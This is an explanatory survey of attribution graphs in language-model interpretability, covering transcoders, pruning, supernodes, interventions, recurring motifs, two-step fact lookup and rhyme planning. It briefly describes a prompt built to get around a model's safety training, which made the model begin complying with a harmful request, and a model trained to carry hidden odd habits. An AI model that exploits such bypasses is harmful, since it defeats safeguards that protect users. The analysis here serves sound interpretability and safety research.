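# Recurring motifs in attribution graphs of language models

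## What is an attribution graph, and what would a recurring motif in one be?

An attribution graph maps the internal steps by which a language model produced one particular output from one particular prompt. Its nodes are mainly features, units of internal activity that often respond to one describable concept, such as Texas. Its edges show how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of later ones. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, set out the construction that much later work follows. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, applied it to the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

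Researchers who trace many attribution graphs report recurring patterns, such as looking up a fact in two steps and planning a later word in advance. Loosely, a motif is any such pattern. A stricter definition must specify what recurs, and that depends on how researchers build the graphs.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The logits determine the probability of each token. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which uses many artificial neurons to process information within a position. Both add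 their output to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything the earlier parts contributed.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each becomes active for many unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret as units of study. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Not everyone accepts that this rules neurons out as units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common alternative, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons.

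### Features and transcoders

Most attribution graphs use features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is for a given input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder multiplies by that activity and adds to its output. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs the activations it receives, so it can show which concepts are present at a point in the model but does not replace the MLP's computation with a readable version.

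Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, checked whether this replacement makes features harder to interpret. They inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of a small model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

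In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, each feature takes its input at one layer but has separate decoder vectors for that layer and every later one. This design is meant to reduce redundancy across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the original model, since any real back-and-forth between its layers disappears from the graph. The largest such transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

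### The replacement model and its local version

Researchers substitute transcoder features for all of a model's MLP layers and study the resulting replacement model in place of the original. The replacement is a rough copy: for an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best one agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

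To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add an error node, a constant equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream, at the values the original model produced on that prompt. With these corrections, the local model's outputs match the original's exactly.

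This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The paper compares it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Error nodes measure what the features fail to explain, and since they have no incoming edges, any trace that reaches one stops there. On a garbled request for password-stealing software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from. Freezing attention leaves a different gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention patterns, but the extension is not yet routine. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and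 colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for this kind of work, still freezes attention and lists the extension as future work.

### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, error nodes and output logits. The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt. The factor w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. It sums every direct route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Their product, A, is the amount s contributed to t on this prompt. Because everything between two features is frozen or linear, a feature's total input, called its preactivation, is the sum of its incoming edges. If that sum exceeds the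 feature's threshold, the feature's activation equals the sum. Otherwise its activation is zero and it does not appear in the graph.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the features that matter are one for Dallas, one for Texas, and one that promotes the output "Austin". The Dallas feature has an activation of 2.0, and there are no other inputs.

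| Edge | Source activation a_s | Weight w | Edge A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Texas → "say Austin" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Dallas → "say Austin" | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The Texas node receives an input of 3.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is also 3.0. The "say Austin" node receives 2.4 from Texas and 0.6 directly from Dallas, for a total of 3.0. Four fifths of its direct input therefore comes from the intermediate fact and one fifth from a shortcut. If w were negative, the edge would be negative, meaning that the source reduced the target's input.

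### Pruning and supernodes

Real graphs are far larger, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output under study. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1. It then scores each node by summing the strengths of all its paths to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. With "say Austin" as the output in the example, Texas scores 0.8. Dallas scores 1.0, the sum of 0.2 for its direct edge and 1.0 × 0.8 for the path through Texas. Dallas therefore ranks first, although its direct edge to the output is the weakest in the graph.

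By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The algorithm's developers call these thresholds arbitrary, and changing them can greatly change the size of the graph. On one prompt about an acronym, node thresholds of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7 left 236, 55 and 27 nodes. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges, while Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) set the node threshold at 40% for some of their experiments in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. A pattern that depends on weak connections may therefore appear at one threshold but not at another.

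The remaining graph is still hard to read, so an annotator groups features that do the same job on the prompt into a supernode and treats them as one step. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model completes the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The team merged them because they feed the same later nodes and only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. The same merger might make no sense on a prompt about digital cameras.

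Grouping features into supernodes, the boxes in published diagrams, is the most subjective step in the procedure. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. Patel and colleagues have since used a language model to group features by short text descriptions of them. By automated scores, the resulting supernodes were about as interpretable as those made by human annotators, but the method doesn't account for where features are in the model or how they connect.

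### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test whether the original model works the same way by changing the activation of some features in the original and measuring the effect on later features and the output. For example, in the graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path led from the word "sport" to "basketball" and another led there from the athlete's name. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features on either path, the score for "basketball" dropped sharply while the features on the other path changed much less, as one would expect if the paths were parallel.

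Some of these confirmations are nearly automatic because, with attention frozen, a source's effect on a feature it feeds directly follows almost entirely from the arithmetic that produced the edge. In the Dallas example, suppressing the Dallas feature lowers the Texas feature nearly by definition. The informative test is whether "say Austin" then falls by more than the 0.6 it loses from the shortcut. Only such indirect effects, especially those on the model's actual output, can show that a chain exists in the original model.

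On average, the graphs predict the results of these tests reasonably well over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers downstream. The team also often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value before the output changed, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

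### Global weights

An attribution graph is valid for one prompt, but a motif is supposed to hold across many, so it would help to know the connections between features independently of any prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that transcoders make these connections, called global weights, available in principle. When one feature acts on another at the same token position without passing through attention, the weight w is the product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. Both vectors are fixed once training ends, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

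Most global weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, even pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call these spurious connections interference, and found them even among the largest positive weights. The weights are easier to interpret within a narrow domain. When they looked only at features active on 10,000 addition problems, they found that features for adding a 6 and a 9 feed features for answers ending in 5, whatever the rest of the sum. Scaling each weight by how often the two features are active together also helps, but it discards some connections of interest, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it. The basic global weights also omit connections that travel through attention.

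### Starting from a task or starting from a trace

Older work on circuits mostly starts from a task. A researcher chooses a class of prompts, builds a dataset of them, and looks for the part of the model responsible for most of its behaviour on that class. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this approach to attribution graphs. It uses the "greater-than" task, in which a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already described a circuit for this task in the small model GPT-2, and Goodfire tested whether the new tools would recover it. With such a dataset, a researcher can count how often a mechanism appears. But the researcher has also decided in advance which prompts belong together, so a mechanism that serves half of one task and half of another will look like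 a component of whichever task the researcher chose.

The alternative is to trace whatever prompt is at hand and compare the graphs afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues argue for this because training may produce mechanisms nobody would think to test for. But they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successes, which they describe as existence proofs from a biased sample. Patel and colleagues used both approaches in one paper. They wrote 100 questions about capitals that require working out an intermediate state or country, and separately traced 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, which a language model then rated for interest.

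Researchers mostly compare attribution graphs by hand. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, describes the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The review suggests merging graphs from many prompts to address this. Merging them requires first deciding which parts of different graphs correspond.

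### Same wiring, same roles or same features

Two subgraphs can share a motif by having the same wiring, even if their nodes stand for different things. The Dallas example has a wiring pattern that Lindsey and colleagues found often, in which one node influences another both directly and through a third, with both effects in the same direction. They call it a coherent feedforward loop, a term from the biologist Uri Alon's classification of patterns in living cells. In network biology, a wiring pattern counts as a motif only if it occurs more often than in comparable randomized networks. *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution* applies that standard to 99 attribution graphs, but it is a weak source, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models.

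Two graphs can also match in the roles their features play, even when the features themselves differ. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, they obtained an analogous graph with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. The state features differ between the two graphs, but in both, a city leads to a state and the state to its capital. This sequence of roles recurs only under the labels that annotators gave to the supernodes.

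In the most literal sense, a motif is a set of features that reappears with the same connections on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues looked for this kind of generalization and found that addition features from arithmetic problems were also active in quite different contexts that required a sum. This test misses cases because transcoders tend to split one concept into many narrow features. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. The same feature can also play different roles on different prompts. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant when the question is about a capital but could be central in a legal prompt.

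Researchers differ in which of these senses of "motif" they use, and often don't specify it. The claim that feedforward loops are common is about wiring, while the claim that a model plans its rhymes in advance is usually about roles, because the planned word and many of the features change from poem to poem. Evidence for one kind of claim does not carry over to the other. For example, relabeling the three nodes of the Dallas example as steps in refusing a harmful request would change their roles but not their wiring.

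## Which patterns have researchers reported seeing again and again?

Near the end of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues list ten patterns they kept noticing in attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they call broad observations. They illustrate most of them with an example or two. They don't state how many graphs they checked for any pattern or what share of those graphs had it, so the list records the impressions of people who had traced many graphs.

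Only some items on the list are motifs, meaning they describe how features act on one another to produce an output. The others describe only which layers or token positions the nodes tend to occupy. This layout helps a reader navigate a graph, but two graphs with the same layout can compute quite different things.

### Where features sit in a graph

In most graphs, paths start at input features, which respond to particular tokens. They then pass through more abstract features and end at output features, which are easiest to understand by the tokens they promote. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Input features responded to the word itself, middle features represented opposites and large size in any language, and output features promoted the word for "large" in the right language. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*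 (2025), a collection of preliminary notes, Chris Olah uses say(X) for an output feature that promotes X, the counterpart of a feature that detects X.

Part of this order is unavoidable, because a graph starts at the prompt's tokens and ends at an output token. To study the middle layers, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on varied topics with their translations. For each pair of versions, they counted the features active on both as a share of those active on either. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while the versions shared more features in the middle layers. The overlap was far from complete, though. Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes of the "small" graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

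A feature is also often active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar incoming and outgoing edges at each token. Lindsey and colleagues call such features "smeared" and suggest that these features maintain a consistent representation of the context, but their list includes no specific example.

Edges can skip many layers. In arithmetic prompts, first-layer features for the equals sign directly promote simple numbers as the output. The tool affects how prominent these long connections are. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

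In many graphs, the final token position also has nodes in all layers, while earlier positions usually have them only in the earlier layers. This suggests that the model fetches information from previous tokens early and does the rest of its computation at the last position. Some of this pattern follows from the architecture, since information can leave an earlier position only through attention, and anything computed there after the last attention step cannot affect the output. The pattern is informative only to the extent that the nodes at earlier positions stop well before that step.

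Researchers have also reported that a single feature can play different roles on different prompts, as with the feature for law and government in Texas. Finding the same feature in two graphs is therefore weak evidence that both contain the same step.

### Information on punctuation and line breaks

Lindsey and colleagues found several cases in which the model holds important information on a line break, full stop or other delimiter. When the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhyme words are active on the line break before the second line. When a user makes a harmful request, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks between the request and the reply. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found information about sentiment on commas, and about the date of news headlines on the full stops that followed them. One plausible reason is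 that the model reads from left to right, so a delimiter is the first position where the whole line or sentence is available.

The couplet provides the best test of location. Changing the features for the planned word altered the rhyme only when the team did it at the line break. This shows where the information matters in one poem, but it is little evidence of how common such storage is.

Punctuation can also have effects that a graph doesn't show. Given a prompt designed to get around its safety training, the model began to answer a harmful request, then broke off with a sentence starting "However". In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence combined with features for harmful requests to promote that word. When the team set the new-sentence features to zero and kept attention frozen, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they also let attention change, the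 model continued to comply. The new-sentence features therefore contributed to the refusal mainly through attention, which the graph holds fixed.

### Several paths to one answer

A source often influences a target through more than one path, as in the feedforward loop of the Dallas graph. In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues make the stronger claim that almost every prompt they investigated has several paths that work in qualitatively different ways. They call this "the rule, not the exception".

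Their main example is the Michael Jordan prompt, where two paths lead to "basketball". The path from the words "plays" and "sport" activates features for sport in general and for naming a sport, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The path from the athlete's name activates features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

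The earlier suppression test, in which each path largely survived the loss of the other, matters because finding several paths is not surprising in itself. An output token's score is a sum of contributions from many features, so nearly any graph with more than a few nodes will contain many routes to that token. Researchers need evidence that the routes do different jobs and can be disrupted separately.

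Addition is a clear example of parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path computes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and another estimates that the sum is near 92. Together they give 95. When researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, but the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91. Both wrong answers kept the correct tens digit, as expected if separate paths supply size and last digit, although the graph doesn't show why the last digits were 8 and 1.

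Parallel paths can also compete. In the interrupted answer to the harmful request, some paths promoted continuing and others promoted refusing. Within the refusal, one group of features promoted "However", while another suppressed it and promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I".

The path with the largest share of influence in a graph doesn't always determine the output. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to have odd habits, including recommending chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, which promoted "chocolate" directly. A much weaker path ran through features that represented the trained habits, but when the team suppressed those features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

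Patel and colleagues found a related arrangement in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their prompt was a sentence about the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* that broke off after "won the Academy Award for Best". The most likely next words all belonged to different award categories, and each category had its own supernode. The paths in this graph lead to different outputs, while those in the basketball graph lead to the same one. The example comes from the team's 1,000 Wikipedia graphs. They reviewed ten by hand and judged two interesting, so the example is little evidence of how common the arrangement is.

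### Features that lower an output

Some late-layer features lower the score of the token the model is about to produce. In the Dallas graph, one such feature typically becomes active just before "Austin" and makes that word less likely, while other features promote it. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar feature for "rabbit" in the couplet. They tentatively call these "confidence reduction features" because they suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence. They don't know the features' exact role, why they are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers.

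The "rabbit" feature also raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Those fragments can spell the same word, so the feature may partly move probability from one way of writing "rabbit" to another. One way to help distinguish this from a general reduction in confidence would be to switch the feature off and check whether the model becomes overconfident, but Lindsey and colleagues describe no such test.

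Researchers also report suppression in what they call default circuits. In the main example, features that represent being unable to answer are active whenever a user addresses the assistant, unless features for a familiar name or known answer suppress them.

### "Boring" circuits

On a typical prompt, a large fraction of the active features and edges do something basic and obvious. In an addition problem, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, and many others promote numbers as output. Without them the model might not answer with a number, but they don't explain how it calculates the sum. Lindsey and colleagues call these circuits "boring" and mostly leave them out of their diagrams.

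Whether a circuit counts as boring depends on the question a researcher is asking. In the harmful exchange, the team wanted to know why the model began to comply. The graphs for its first few words mainly showed grammar, copying and induction (continuing a repeated sequence as it went before), with no strong path towards refusal. The boring circuits were therefore a large part of the explanation. Anthropic describes copying as turning a feature that detects X into the matching say(X) feature, an operation that could apply to almost any subject.

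If a motif is a set of features that recurs across many graphs, boring circuits, the routine parts that researchers set aside, are probably among the most common motifs. A list of interesting patterns leaves these circuits out, so it can't show what share of the model's computation the interesting patterns account for.

### Reports from other groups

*The Circuits Research Landscape*, the review by Lindsey and colleagues, reports some of the same patterns in smaller models. Gemma-2-2B, for example, reaches "Austin" both through Texas features and through a shortcut. The review also adds patterns that are not on the earlier list, such as features that track the ends of clauses, which Hanna and Mueller found in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded".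 Altering these features affected how the model continued the sentence.

Other features track letters, such as whether a word begins with A. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to combine dedicated "-ent" features with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The review leaves open whether the models really combine such rough rules or whether the transcoder has split one rule into fragments. Goodfire's study of the greater-than task found a similar mixture. Some features promoted larger numbers only after particular years, while others did so after any year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help make the answer larger.

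Two studies from 2026 measured recurrence directly, though neither was designed to test the 2025 list. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* describes graphs that end at a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal activity. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs varied. This is evidence of a shared core, but a random feature is a weak baseline because most features are inactive on any given prompt.

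*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different examples of the same task. Large components, such as whole MLP layers, recurred across examples, but individual neurons mostly did not. Under a strict threshold for what counted as shared, less than 2% of the neurons in one example's circuit belonged to the common circuit for the task. Whether a pattern recurs can depend on the size of the components being compared. A whole MLP layer takes part in so many computations that finding it in two circuits is weak evidence that they work alike.

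The table gives the evidence for each pattern. "Impression" means researchers reported a pattern after looking at many graphs but did not count how often it appeared.

| Pattern | Computation or layout | Sense of motif | Kind of evidence | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, abstract and output features | Layout | Roles | Impression; measured overlap between translations | No count of graphs |
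| Several paths to one target | Computation | Wiring | Impression; interventions on examples | None given |
| Parallel mechanisms | Computation | Roles | Impression; interventions on examples | None given, only "almost every prompt" |
| Features repeated over neighbouring tokens | Layout | Same feature within one graph | Impression | None given |
| Connections that skip layers | Layout | Wiring | Impression | None given |
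| Information on punctuation | Layout | Roles | Impression; intervention on a couplet | None given |
| Nodes at earlier tokens only in early layers | Layout | None of the three | Impression | None given |
| One feature with different roles | Neither | Same feature | Impression | None given |
| Default circuits | Computation | Roles | Interventions on examples | "Several instances" |
| Late suppressing features | Computation, purpose unknown | Roles | Impression | None given; two examples |
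| "Boring" circuits | Computation | Roles | Impression | None given |
| Lookup through an intermediate fact | Computation | Roles | Counted cases; interventions | Patel and colleagues: 97 of 100 prompts |
| Clause-boundary features | Computation | Roles | Intervention | None given |
| Letter-level features | Computation | Roles | Impression | None given |
| Shared core of features for a concept | Neither | Same features | Counted cases | 100 prompts; 6 to 21 times the rate of a random feature |

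## How does a model look up a fact in two steps, and how often is this found?

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can reach the right answer, Austin, in at least two ways. It can work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. Or it can go straight from Dallas to Austin, perhaps because it memorized a similar sentence in training. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened. They call the first way multi-hop lookup. Each recalled fact is a hop, and the unstated entity that joins the two facts, here Texas, is the bridge entity.

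### Earlier work on two-step recall

This question predates attribution graphs. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with defining the "compositionality gap" in 2023. The term describes models' failure to answer some two-hop questions even though they know both facts. For example, a model might know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but still fail to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

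Two papers from 2024 tested whether models make the connection without writing out the steps. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* used 19 types of description for the bridge entity, such as the singer of a song or the organization that a person founded. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* removed questions in which a name reveals the bridge entity. For example, a model could guess from the name alone that the University of Washington is in the United States. For birth countries and university locations, the researchers showed two language models only the name and dropped the question if either model guessed the country. The International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, passed this filter.

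### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The main part of the graph has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote capital cities. Both branches feed into "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin" as the output. Each branch narrows the answer, since Texas alone would also fit Houston and "say a capital" alone would also fit Sacramento.

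A more direct path also runs from Dallas to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. The team concludes that the model does reason in two steps on this prompt but also uses a shortcut. The review by Lindsey and colleagues reports the same for Gemma-2-2B.

The team checked the graph against the original model by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the team inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

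These results support the claim that there are two separate branches. They don't show that the answer depends on Texas, because Dallas feeds both the two-step path and the shortcut, so inhibiting it weakens both.

Swapping one state for another is more informative. The team took the California features from the graph for a prompt about Oakland. They then ran the Dallas prompt unchanged while inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

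Lindsey and colleagues could also change the answer with features for other places, but places that are not US states sometimes needed larger injections. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt. If so, the second step is partly specialized for states rather than a general lookup of any territory's capital. Alternatively, the injected features may have captured those places less completely, which would require larger injections for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

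### When is an active concept a real step?

Texas features could be active merely because Dallas and Texas are associated, without contributing to the answer. A linear probe that detects Texas can't rule this out. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) makes this point about its own probes, which predict the bridge entity at each hop of a question (Texas, in the Dallas question). To test whether the model uses a bridge entity, the researchers added an intervention using a second question whose correct entity differed from the original's at only one hop, which let them measure the effect of that entity alone.

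The Texas features allow the same kind of test. The table shows what each possible mechanism predicts.

| Mechanism | Suppress Texas | Swap Texas for California |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step path only | "Austin" becomes much less likely | The answer changes to "Sacramento" |
| Shortcut only; Texas is active but unused | Little change | The answer stays "Austin" |
| Both paths | "Austin" becomes somewhat less likely | "Sacramento", if the path through the state outweighs the shortcut |

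The swap result rules out the second row for the Dallas prompt, at least if the injected features act as they normally would. It doesn't distinguish the first row from the third, and the evidence for a shortcut comes from the graph. It also doesn't show how much each path contributes on an ordinary run, because the team changed the features by more than they normally vary.

### The intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts

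Patel and colleagues used their 100 questions about capitals to test how often they could find the intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B. Fifty questions each name a place in a different US state, such as Anchorage in Alaska, and fifty name a place in another country, such as Munich in Germany. The researchers pruned each graph to roughly 40 to 80 nodes and used a language model to group its features into supernodes. They counted the step as found when a supernode's label matched the name of the state or country, and they checked doubtful matches by hand.

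The method found the step in 97 prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for the right state or country, but the language model had failed to group them. The third graph had no such features after pruning, perhaps because the model used only a shortcut or because the features were too weak to survive a strict threshold.

A matching label is weaker evidence than the swap, because the method ignores how features connect. It can find a Texas supernode without establishing that Texas links Dallas to Austin. The graph for Wilmington, whose state capital is Dover, also contained supernodes for Philadelphia and New Jersey, which are near Wilmington but are not steps towards Dover. In the prompt about Cancun, the bridge entity is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City, so a supernode labeled "say Mexico" could be the intermediate step or the start of the answer.

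Patel and colleagues therefore also changed the supernodes' activity in the original model. Setting an intermediate supernode to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability. These changes are milder than the negative multiples used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results make it unlikely that the intermediate concepts generally had no effect on the answers. The paper's text gives the direction of the effect but not its average size, so it's unclear how much the answers depended on the intermediate step.

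The effect was in the same direction on prompts the model had initially got wrong. The model still represented the right state or country, and strengthening that representation helped. This suggests that at least part of the failure came after the first hop.

All 100 prompts were written to need two steps, so the 97% measures how often the method finds an intermediate step where researchers expect one, not how often models use two-step lookup in ordinary text. Estimating the latter would require prompts that weren't chosen for this purpose, like the 1,000 Wikipedia snippets in the same paper. The experiment also has no comparison prompts that name the same places without asking about capitals. Such prompts would show how often "Texas" appears simply because the prompt mentions Dallas.

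Questions about capitals also suit the method unusually well, because every intermediate step has a proper name that can appear in a label. On about 200 addition problems, the same procedure produced 1,885 supernodes, and only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to digits or other surface features of the prompt. The recovery rate for capitals is a poor guide to how well the method would find intermediate steps that are harder to name.

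### Shortcuts and failures with other relations

The graphs that Patel and colleagues annotated include a few analogies about currencies and languages. For "Mexico:peso :: US:", which the model completes with "dollar", both the language model and human annotators found one supernode for currency and another for the United States. The prompt states the country, so the model doesn't have to infer a bridge entity, although Patel and colleagues call this a two-step analogy. The graph resembles only the second half of the Dallas graph, in which Texas combines with "capital".

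*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) covers a wider range, with multilingual questions built from 29 types of relation. One question asks for the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship. Canada is the bridge entity that links Harper to the answer, Ottawa. The set also includes a separate question for each fact, so researchers can tell whether a model lacks a fact or knows both but fails to combine them. Geography still makes up a large part of the set, with a country as the bridge entity in 18,893 instances.

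Each question also has a control version that leaves out the person, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?" If a model still favours Ottawa, it may be guessing from the form of the question. But the control can't detect a memorized link between Harper and Ottawa, the kind of shortcut found in the Dallas graph. Ruling that out requires intervening on the model's representation of Canada, as in the swap of Texas for California.

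Correct answers to new combinations of facts do not prove two-step reasoning either. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a trivial task to artificial training data, in which each bridge entity maps to itself. Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) could then answer two-hop questions of a kind absent from their training. But the paper found that a one-layer model did so through a form of shortcut, without step-by-step reasoning. It also reports widespread shortcut-like memorization in modern language models that had no explicit training on two-hop questions. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin therefore seems less likely to be specific to one prompt.

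A model can also complete the first hop and fail at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that Biran and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) found that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has correctly retrieved. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes some of these errors to timing. A model runs through its layers once for each token. If it identifies Texas only in a late layer, the earlier layers that could have supplied the capital of Texas have already run. Some researchers have proposed giving earlier layers access to information from later ones.

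Longer chains make the timing problem worse. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* reports that models trained on multi-hop questions look up the bridge entities one by one in successive layers. Its theoretical analysis shows that this method requires more layers as the number of hops grows.

Not all recall follows that order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes cases in which information about a later hop appears in earlier layers than information about the hop before it. The paper argues that recall through successive layers can't explain this, and proposes that context accumulated across tokens also guides which facts a model recalls. In the Dallas prompt, for instance, "capital", "state" and "Dallas" together might make Austin more likely before the model has clearly identified Texas. Influence in an attribution graph runs only from earlier layers to later ones,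 so Texas features that appear only in later layers than the "say Austin" features can't have activated them.

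## What does planning ahead look like in a graph, and is it one pattern?

Unlike the Texas features in the Dallas graph, which represent a word the model never writes, features in some other graphs represent a word the model writes several tokens later. Rhyme is the best-known case. A model that predicts one token at a time could arrive at the same couplet in two ways. It could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write the line to fit.

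### The couplet about a carrot

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced back from "rabbit", they found important parts of the graph on the line break before the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and features for the subject jointly promoting "rabbit" at the last moment. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et", which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break. These candidate features then activate "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, which promote the output.

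A second graph, traced back from the word "like", contains the same "rabbit" features, which activate features that typically precede comparisons such as "like a". The planned word therefore helps produce the phrase that leads up to it. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed that phrase too, and the model wrote "a powerful habit".

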